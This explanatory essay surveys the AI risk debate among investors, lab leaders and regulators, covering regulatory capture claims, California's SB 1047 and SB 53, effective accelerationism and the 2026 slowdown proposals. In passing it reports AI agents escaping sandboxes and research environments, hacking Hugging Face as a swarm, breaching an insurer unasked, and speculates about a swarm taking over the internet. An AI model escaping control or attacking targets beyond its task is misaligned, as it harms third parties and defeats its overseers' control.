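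But a strange group's belief can still be true. Alan Turing, and later Norbert Wiener, gave their warnings decades before there were any rationalists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, came to similar fears late in careers spent outside the movement. Andreessen's definition also fits some techno-optimists quite well, since his essay foresees a "material utopia" that heroic engineers will bring about if frightened officials let them.

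Critics use the word "cult" for people on opposite sides of the AI risk debate. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) applies it to Anthropic, which talks piously about preventing an AI apocalypse while, in his view, bringing one closer. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) portrays Coxon's resignation as part of an organized campaign by people who had feared AI long before Coxon joined the industry. Yet Goertzel accepts that Coxon is technically able and seems sincere, and he repeats a report that Coxon left two months before his shares vested. A network of friends may explain why so many people heard the warning, but it is irrelevant to whether the warning is correct.

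### Censorship and the all-powerful state

In his essay, Andreessen warned readers not to let the "thought police" suppress AI (Fortune, 2023). He accepts that every society bans some material, such as child pornography. But he argues that once a system for restricting speech exists, officials and activists will keep demanding that it cover more. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so whoever decides what it may say would have enormous influence over what people learn and believe.

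Governments have already given some grounds for the fear of political control over AI. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he called "woke" ideology. Political pressure on AI output therefore also comes from the side Andreessen supports. Companies make mistakes of their own, as in 2024, when Google paused its Gemini model's pictures of people after it drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

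Andreessen says that the slide toward more censorship is inevitable, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, ended its American fact-checking program in January 2025 and loosened its rules on speech. He also misuses "alignment" to mean mainly the policing of harmful speech. Researchers generally use the word to mean making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. For example, a rule against AI agents breaking into a health database doesn't restrict anyone's opinions. The hardest cases fall between preventing harm and restricting speech, such as a filter that blocks instructions for growing a dangerous virus but also obstructs a vaccine researcher.

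Peter Thiel fears a broader loss of freedom. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he suggested that a modern Antichrist could take power by promising to save people from catastrophe, and he named Eliezer Yudkowsky as the kind of person he had in mind. Andreessen made a secular version of this argument in 2023. He wrote that because AI is only "math and code", stopping it would require a world government that monitored every computer.

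His later forecast weakens that argument. In a January 2026 interview, a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, he predicts "a very small number of 'God models'" in huge data centers, with many smaller models below them, according to the text Longport published. Governments could inspect those few data centers without monitoring people's laptops. The smaller models are harder to control, and they tend to catch up with the older large ones. Inspection would therefore give time to prepare for a dangerous ability, but it could not keep that ability scarce forever.

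### The race with China

Andreessen thinks the greatest danger is that China will dominate AI and spread its methods of surveillance and control around the world. He wants the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and outcompete China, as it outcompeted the Soviet Union under Ronald Reagan. The argument works on politicians, and Andreessen said in July 2023 that his conversations in Washington "go very differently" once someone mentions China (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*).

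He is right that a pause by American companies alone would help their Chinese rivals. But winning helps only if the winner can control what it has built. A lead also gives a country time to be careful. A country that is eight months ahead can test for five months and still finish first, but its lead won't make it safer if it treats every month of testing as a defeat.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, questions whether the United States and China are in a single race. In Metacast's *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he says that they have very different goals for AI. If he is right, an American slowdown in the pursuit of superhuman AI would give China less of an advantage than Andreessen fears.

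China also restrained its own industry in 2026. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. In November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

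These steps weaken the claim that China will race ahead whatever anyone else does, and they suggest that some agreement on the most dangerous systems is possible. But they do not show that China would accept a pause. The export controls partly protect Chinese technology from competitors, and the government counts political control as part of AI safety. An agreement would need inspections that both governments trusted.

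### What investors say now

Andreessen has kept the same conclusion as his influence has grown. He now advises the president as a member of the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Andreessen and Girishankar. In a June 2026 interview with the writer Michael Malice, which a16z published as *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he argued that many common fears of technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. But his reasoning has changed since 2023, when he said that AI could not acquire harmful aims. By 2026 he was blaming other people's writing for giving it such aims.

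The entrepreneur Stephen Messer is just as dismissive. In *The death of humanity* (2026), he wrote that everyone who tells the story of AI doom "is selling you something" and that a "magical age" is arriving. His article appeared the same day Fortune reported the four new incidents at OpenAI.

No prominent investor in this camp appears to have publicly reversed his position, but David Sacks made a testable argument. In August 2025, when he was the White House adviser on AI, he wrote that the "doomer" forecasts had been wrong because they expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar abilities and their makers were competing hard. Several leading companies are still closely matched. But AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research, so the self-improvement that Sacks dismissed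 looks more plausible than it did then.

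## Is fear of AI a way for big companies to shut out rivals?

Large companies sometimes support regulation because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. Marc Andreessen and David Sacks accuse leading AI companies of doing this, but there is little evidence for the accusation. Most of the biggest AI companies fought or declined to back California's two main safety bills, which were written to spare most startups. Anthropic is the main exception, and the federal bill it drafted in 2026 was so mild that safety advocates attacked it. Even when a company does profit from warning about AI, the warning may still be correct.

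### Baptists and bootleggers

The accusation draws on Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he published in 1983 as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s and had seen many rules that cost a great deal and achieved little. Many of the regulators knew economics quite well, though he had assumed they needed lessons in it. He was more surprised that companies did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them.

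Yandle concluded that a rule can have two very different groups of supporters. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was harmful. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked these laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and regulators were content because a simple ban is easy to enforce. His oldest example is the London weavers, who got a clause into Magna Carta that required all cloth in England to match London's dimensions.

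Yandle's theory explains who supports a rule and why it takes a particular form. Treating alcoholics, for example, would also have reduced the harm from drinking, but it would not have helped the bootleggers. Yandle did not argue that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

Andreessen applied the theory to AI in his June 2023 essay for a16z. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could be catastrophic, and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and free models. He says the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and which left those banks larger than ever.

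The banking example is weaker than it looks. The biggest banks grew partly by taking over failing rivals in 2008, two years before the law, and they lobbied against much of it. But small banks did struggle with the cost of the new rules, and in 2018 Congress relaxed them for small and medium-sized banks.

Andreessen also says that people paid to warn about AI are probably bootleggers. This stretches the theory, because a bootlegger profits from the rule itself, and a safety researcher does not gain customers when a startup closes. She may still have a reason to exaggerate the danger, just as an investor in AI has a reason to play it down.

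### How a rule can favor large firms

Economists call it regulatory capture when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. It is possible because many compliance costs are about the same for large and small companies.

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on testing, audits and lawyers. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 50% for a startup that brings in $10 million. If the law closes enough startups to bring the large company an extra $50 million in profit, that company comes out $45 million ahead and has a good reason to support the law.

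If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing. The large company still pays $5 million but gains no customers, because its small competitors stay in business. The law then slightly handicaps the large company, which it would have helped without the exemption.

Matt Perault worked on policy at Meta for more than eight years. He now makes the argument about unequal costs as head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz. He told Lawfare that he wants small companies to be able to compete, not to receive favors. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, he said that some of the firm's startups may not have a general counsel.

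Andreessen and Horowitz had already turned this argument into a political program in their Little Tech Agenda of July 2024. They wrote that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by persuading governments to adopt rules that newcomers cannot meet. They promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

But some of their demands would not help small companies compete with large ones. They complain that regulators stop big companies from buying startups. The hope of a sale encourages people to found companies, but each sale removes a possible rival to the buyer. Later in 2024, a16z issued a joint statement on AI policy with Microsoft that presented large institutions and "scrappy upstarts" as partners. Tech Policy Press criticized the Little Tech Agenda more harshly, arguing that its real target was the Federal Trade Commission, which had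 punished companies for deceiving customers about AI.

Perault's firm would rather regulate harmful uses of AI than its development, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. This would spare a startup that trains a model and harms nobody. The approach works well against a fraudster who uses AI to imitate a customer's voice, because there is a person to prosecute, but less well when an agent breaks into a database that its user never asked it to touch.

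### The same charge from the left

Critics on the left accused OpenAI of much the same thing in 2023. An essay in The Nation called talk of extinction a marketing strategy that made AI products sound powerful and distracted from existing harms, such as surveillance and underpaid labor. It pointed out that Sam Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over the EU's planned AI rules. At the same time, he was proposing a system that would let only companies with enough resources for safety work develop advanced AI.

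Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023. It was reasonable to suspect that OpenAI wanted to shut out rivals, because licensing is the kind of rule most likely to protect established companies. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. If licensing was a plan to shut out competitors, he abandoned it while OpenAI was still one of the companies best able to afford a license.

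The Nation and Andreessen draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same accusation. Andreessen wants governments to leave AI developers alone, while The Nation's essay objects that the public has almost no say in what the industry builds. So even if the accusation is true, it does not settle how much regulation AI needs.

### Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known version of the charge came from Sacks in October 2025, while he was still at the White House. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted on X about his fears of AI, Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The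 Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Dario Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but that Congress was moving too slowly. Anthropic had therefore supported SB 53, a California bill that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The bill exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

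The exemption is a good answer to Sacks, but the point about customers answers him only in part. Some startups are Anthropic's customers, such as one that builds a legal assistant on its models. Others compete with Anthropic by training cheaper models of their own, and Anthropic could profit from a rule that hurt only those competitors.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks replied that any AI agency would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses, and that models would wait in long queues while Chinese companies moved ahead. He accuses Amodei of thinking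 frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he himself opposes centralizing it because of that power.

Baker's complaint is in tension with Sacks's. Baker blames Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. If he is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic too, and they make sense as a business strategy only if they hurt its rivals more.

Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates the danger to competition. He writes that restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where training one model can cost billions of dollars and there are already few competitors.

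Sacks would rather rely on product liability. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the two companies in September 2026 to slow down if they were worried, and to stop asking for rules in return. Liability avoids the queue he fears, but it can also favor large firms, since one lawsuit might bankrupt a startup and barely affect Google. And no company could pay for the damage from a true catastrophe.

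### What the companies did

If big AI companies use fear to win rules that protect them from rivals, they should support expensive safety bills, and startups should oppose those bills. Opposition from startups is a weak test because most companies dislike rules that might cost them money. The big companies' behavior is a better test because supporting such bills would be unusual.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, is the best test of whether big companies use fear of AI to shut out rivals, because the bill was demanding. Fortune (2024) reported that it would have required developers to follow safety protocols, be able to shut down a runaway model, and report security incidents, and would have made them liable if their AI ran out of control. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop or used a set amount of computing power, according to Campus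 Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

| Company or group | Position the charge predicts | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support | Opposed |
| Google | Support | Opposed unless amended |
| Meta | Support | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Support | Officially neutral |
| Anthropic | Support | Cautious support after amendments |
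| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Opposed |
| Y Combinator and more than 130 founders | Oppose | Opposed |

Google wrote that SB 1047, California's AI regulation bill, would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation, according to The Markup (2024). A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was neutral but preferred a national law. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill. Every major AI company was lobbying against it or belonged to a trade group that was, although members do not always agree with their trade groups.

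Even Anthropic asked for extensive changes to the bill, mainly to reduce the state's power to act before harm had occurred, which is not how a company seeking costly rules would behave. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain. The blog Astral Codex Ten lists one other supporter among the AI companies, Elon Musk's xAI. It was then a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI, so if such rules protect established companies from rivals, xAI had reason to fear them.

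The startups had a better case than the $100 million threshold suggests. In its letter opposing the bill, a16z (2024) said the bill would create arbitrary obstacles in a competitive industry. Few startups trained models that expensive, but many built products on models that Meta gave away. If the bill had frightened Meta into keeping its models private, those startups would have lost the free models they relied on, even though the bill required nothing of them. Meta's practice of giving models away also helps explain why it opposed the bill, because a company cannot easily control a model once anyone can download and change it.

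SB 53, a much milder bill that became law in 2025, produced a similar division. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it openly, The Decoder reported. A California Assembly analysis lists labor and AI safety groups among the other supporters. Two technology trade groups opposed the bill, the Chamber of Progress outright and TechNet unless legislators amended it. OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies in the world, used the Little Tech argument against the bill, even though it exempted small companies. OpenAI's letter to Newsom did not name SB 53 but urged him to avoid rules that might drive startups out of California, according to AI News.

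Anthropic might still have benefited. It endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill would formalize safety practices that leading labs already followed, so complying would require little new work from Anthropic and more from a rival that had published less. This would be a mild kind of bootlegging, but the rivals at a disadvantage would be other giants, and the public would learn more about their safety plans. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

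The record therefore contradicts the general charge that large AI companies use fear of AI to shut out rivals. They looked more like they were doing so in 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft were proposing licenses, than they have since legislators began writing bills.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would have independent evaluators check the labs' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon,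 a cyberattack, or a model that escaped its developer's control.

Safety advocates thought this was much too weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July.

- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the labs could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.
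- The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
- The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin said this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.
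- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim preferred Anthropic's draft on some points, including the security of AI companies and the risks of automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said in a post that a few congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's published ideas as legislation, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that Amodei later said he had not read the draft himself.

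The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic uses fear to obtain burdensome rules. A company with that plan would have asked for strict licenses that only a rich lab could get. Anthropic instead proposed light duties and strong protection against having its own models blocked. The proposal may well be self-interested, but in the ordinary way that companies try to limit the government's power over them.

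Sacks attacked the same draft as too broad. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that he added on November 30 that the leading models now use about 100 times that much computing.

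Arithmetic supports his concern about the number. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, then 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A well-funded startup can afford that, and the cost falls as chips improve. A fixed threshold therefore covers smaller and smaller companies each year unless the law exempts them by revenue, as SB 53 does, or raises the threshold over time. Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, so part of this dispute is about which companies the rules should cover.

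Both sets of critics could be right, because a law can impose paperwork on too many companies and still fail to stop a dangerous model. But if Bullock is right that evaluators would compete to sell cheap and easy checks, the cost to startups would be smaller than Sacks fears.

### Who gains, and is the danger real?

Andreessen himself wrote that questioning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. If a company stands to profit from fear of AI, that is a reason to check its warnings independently, but it does not show that they are false.

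Academic researchers and others who do not sell AI can offer independent opinions on it. There is also evidence from actual incidents. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such incidents make The Nation's theory that these dangers are mostly marketing harder to believe than it was in 2023, when the dangers were mostly predictions.

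Companies that stood to profit from regulation have supported it before when the danger was real. DuPont, the largest maker of the spray-can chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came out in favor of international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell the substitutes and probably expected to gain from a treaty that forced everyone to switch.

Suspicion of a company's motives is more useful for checking the details of a rule than for judging whether the danger is real. A legislator who suspected DuPont of greed had good reason to ask whether the treaty favored DuPont's substitutes, but no reason to doubt the measurements of the ozone layer. A legislator equally suspicious of Anthropic's draft would ask why a lab may pay its own evaluator and why the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper.

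## Do the builders agree with one another about AI?

The builders agree that AI could make people much richer and healthier, but they disagree sharply about its dangers. Some expect the market to keep AI safe, while several people who run leading labs have warned that it could kill everyone. By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wanted to slow its development, while the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Builders who share the same view of the danger often differ over who should decide how fast AI is developed.

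| Person or movement | How dangerous is advanced AI? | Who should set the pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists | Less dangerous than stagnation | The market |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Manageable | Each company for itself |
| Peter Thiel | Less dangerous than a world government set up to contain it | No global authority |
| Vitalik Buterin (Ethereum) | Could replace people as the dominant species | Mostly markets and courts, with a worldwide emergency brake |
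| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Catastrophic if people lose control | Labs and governments, through shared standards |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Catastrophic if companies build it carelessly | Governments, working with the labs |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | Possibly fatal to humanity | Rival labs that check one another |

### Effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. In the transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he says it began in live audio chats on Twitter, where he and an anonymous user called bayeslord used to talk about the meaning of life. The two bonded when they "started ripping on EAs [effective altruists] and AI safety." Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon on his podcast, describes e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to people who spread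 distrust of technology.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) based the movement on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They start from dissipative adaptation, a theory by the physicist Jeremy England. He proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of that energy, which might help explain how life began. Jezos and bayeslord extend the idea to civilizations. In their view, the universe favors larger and smarter civilizations because these capture more energy, so people should help the process along. They see AI as the obvious next step because smarter civilizations can find more energy.

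One contributor to the online discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* objects that something isn't good just because the universe tends toward it. He writes that accelerationists answer this point by saying that fighting the universe is pointless. But if the outcome were inevitable, nobody would need a movement to bring it about. Energy use is also a poor measure of progress, since few people would call a forest fire an improvement even though it releases in an afternoon the energy that trees took decades to store.

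The accelerationists have a better argument that doesn't depend on physics. They say competition among many companies corrects mistakes faster than any central authority can. Whether that is enough depends on what happens to people once machines can do everything they do. In their notes, the founders express no special loyalty to biological life. Studio Dirt says the movement wants to preserve both human consciousness and "whatever consciousness might come" after it.

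According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Verdon doesn't think AI would kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. That explains why extinction would be bad, but not why it wouldn't happen. The commenter adds that accelerationists trust markets to keep AI working for people. Markets punish a company whose product harms its customers, but they do much less for outsiders, such as the Australians whose health insurer an OpenAI agent breached in June 2026. Markets also serve whoever has money to spend. If machines did all the work and controlled the companies, the economy could keep growing without serving people.

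### Buterin and defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Marc Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with his essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it usually does serious harm. But he made an exception for AI, which he described as a new kind of mind that could overtake people and become the dominant species. He called his alternative "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for defense and decentralization.

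Buterin wants to speed up inventions that help defenders more than attackers. His examples include indoor air filtration, which protects people from both flu and engineered viruses. Filters work from the first day of an outbreak, whereas a vaccine takes months. They also don't require anyone to decide who is dangerous, so they give governments little new power over citizens.

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders, however. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how frontier AI systems found serious flaws in the internet's core software, which set off an urgent effort to repair them. An attacker with the same systems could have exploited the flaws instead. The outcome depended on who found them first, which d/acc alone cannot determine.

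In January 2025 Buterin went further than most defenders of decentralization would. He preferred to start with legal liability, but if that proved too weak, he suggested building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so no government could shut down its rivals' chips while keeping its own running. His proposal shows that a techno-optimist can support a pause, at least as an emergency measure.

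### Altman's essays

Altman wrote in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His best-known early essay, "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), is mostly about money. He expected AI to do more and more of the world's work, which would make goods cheap but also shift income from workers to the owners of companies and land.

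He therefore proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land, with the proceeds divided among all adult citizens. He put American companies at about $50 trillion and land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in a decade but that the tax would reduce their value by about 15%. Taxing the resulting $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. The plan combines heavy redistribution with confidence in markets, as most founders did in the 2017 survey.

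His later essays were more confident about the technology. In "The Intelligence Age" (2024) he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be only "a few thousand days" away. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) he said the takeoff had begun and would feel manageable to the people living through it. He wanted researchers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He said much less about what should happen if alignment took longer than expected. By late 2026 his proposed answer was to limit how capable the systems could become.

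### Amodei's hopes and warnings

Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) is as hopeful as anything Andreessen has written. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Unlike Andreessen, he explains what would limit the speedup. Even with more intelligent scientists, cells take time to grow and clinical trials take time to show whether a drug works.

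Amodei's essays grew more anxious in 2026. In January he published "The Adolescence of Technology", a warning about AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. In June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

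By September Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had acted as a swarm, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

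He still thinks the pause that Musk and others demanded in 2023 "made little sense". Models were so weak then, he writes, that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point about alignment research. But companies could have used a pause to improve their security, and governments could have used it to write laws, and neither task needed a more capable model.

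### Musk and Thiel

Musk's view of the danger has changed less than his response to it. In 2014 he compared building AI to "summoning the demon". A year later he helped found OpenAI, partly because he did not trust Google with the technology. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause and registered his own AI company, xAI.

Musk is just as extreme about the benefits. In July 2026 he predicted that AI and robots would produce so much by 2036 that money would no longer matter. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He also expects people to become something like "pet Labradors" to superintelligent machines, although he has backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

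Musk does not trust officials to judge whether a model is safe. He would rather give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, because they understand the technology and have an incentive to find a rival's mistakes. But they would also have an incentive to delay a rival's launch, and they might be lenient with one another if every lab wanted to release something risky.

Thiel has moved the other way. He was an early donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, but by 2025 he was more afraid of what governments might do in the name of safety. In an interview that June, he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that AI was probably about as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s. If so, AI will bring neither paradise nor extinction. Thiel wants it anyway because he has long complained of stagnation and thinks little else is advancing. When Douthat asked whether he wanted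 the human race to endure, he hesitated for some time before saying yes.

### What the people building AI believe

Unlike these men, most AI researchers do not publish their opinions. Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley culture, held hour-long conversations with researchers at frontier labs and promised not to quote them by name. She described what she heard to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026.

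Sun asked the builders what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs in school. Almost all of them, libertarians and leftists alike, said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to eliminate a great many jobs within a few years. Some are building it because they are hopeful about what it will do for humanity, others because they think someone will build it anyway, and others because they want to secure their own place before a "permanent underclass" forms.

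A smaller group doesn't much care whether people stay in charge. One man told Sun at a conference that he worried less about what would happen to humans than about a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show". Another influential figure said he was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun does not think this view is common inside the labs.

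She also found that "doomer" had become one of the lowest-status labels in Silicon Valley, while young founders won admiration by promising to automate all human labor. She worries that the label discourages talented young people from working on safety, although technical safety research has partly escaped the stigma because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's risks.

Sun's findings are valuable because people speak more freely off the record, but her interviews can't show how common any opinion is. She picked the people she spoke to, some of whom were friends, and has not published a count of their answers. Still, the interviews make it hard to believe that researchers keep building only because they see no danger.

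### The slowdown debate of 2026

Other leaders had to take sides after Amodei's September essay, and Huamani (2026) collected their answers in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction and proposed a standards body modeled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, probably funded by the industry. Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of labs to control it.

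Zuckerberg disagreed. He argued that every lab already has good reason to train its models safely, because it could face heavy liability if they caused harm, and that each can slow down without waiting for the others. Huang, whose company sells most of the chips the labs use, thought market forces were enough and that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

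OpenAI's experience suggests that the market does not reliably reward caution. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If careful companies fall behind, each of them has a reason to wait for a rule that also binds its rivals.

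On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text:

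perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A lower score is better, and the measure is convenient because anyone can test different models on the same text. But a company could make a model much more capable by giving it more tools or more time to work, without changing its perplexity. Constantin also notes that the proposal sets no initial limit and doesn't name anyone to enforce it.

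Earlier the same day, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to protect the model better from theft and improve its alignment.

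Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Both can be right, since Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead while everyone else gains almost no time.

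Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, was more impressed by a second measure, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. He expects this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. Amodei wants a law requiring every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two months.

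### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

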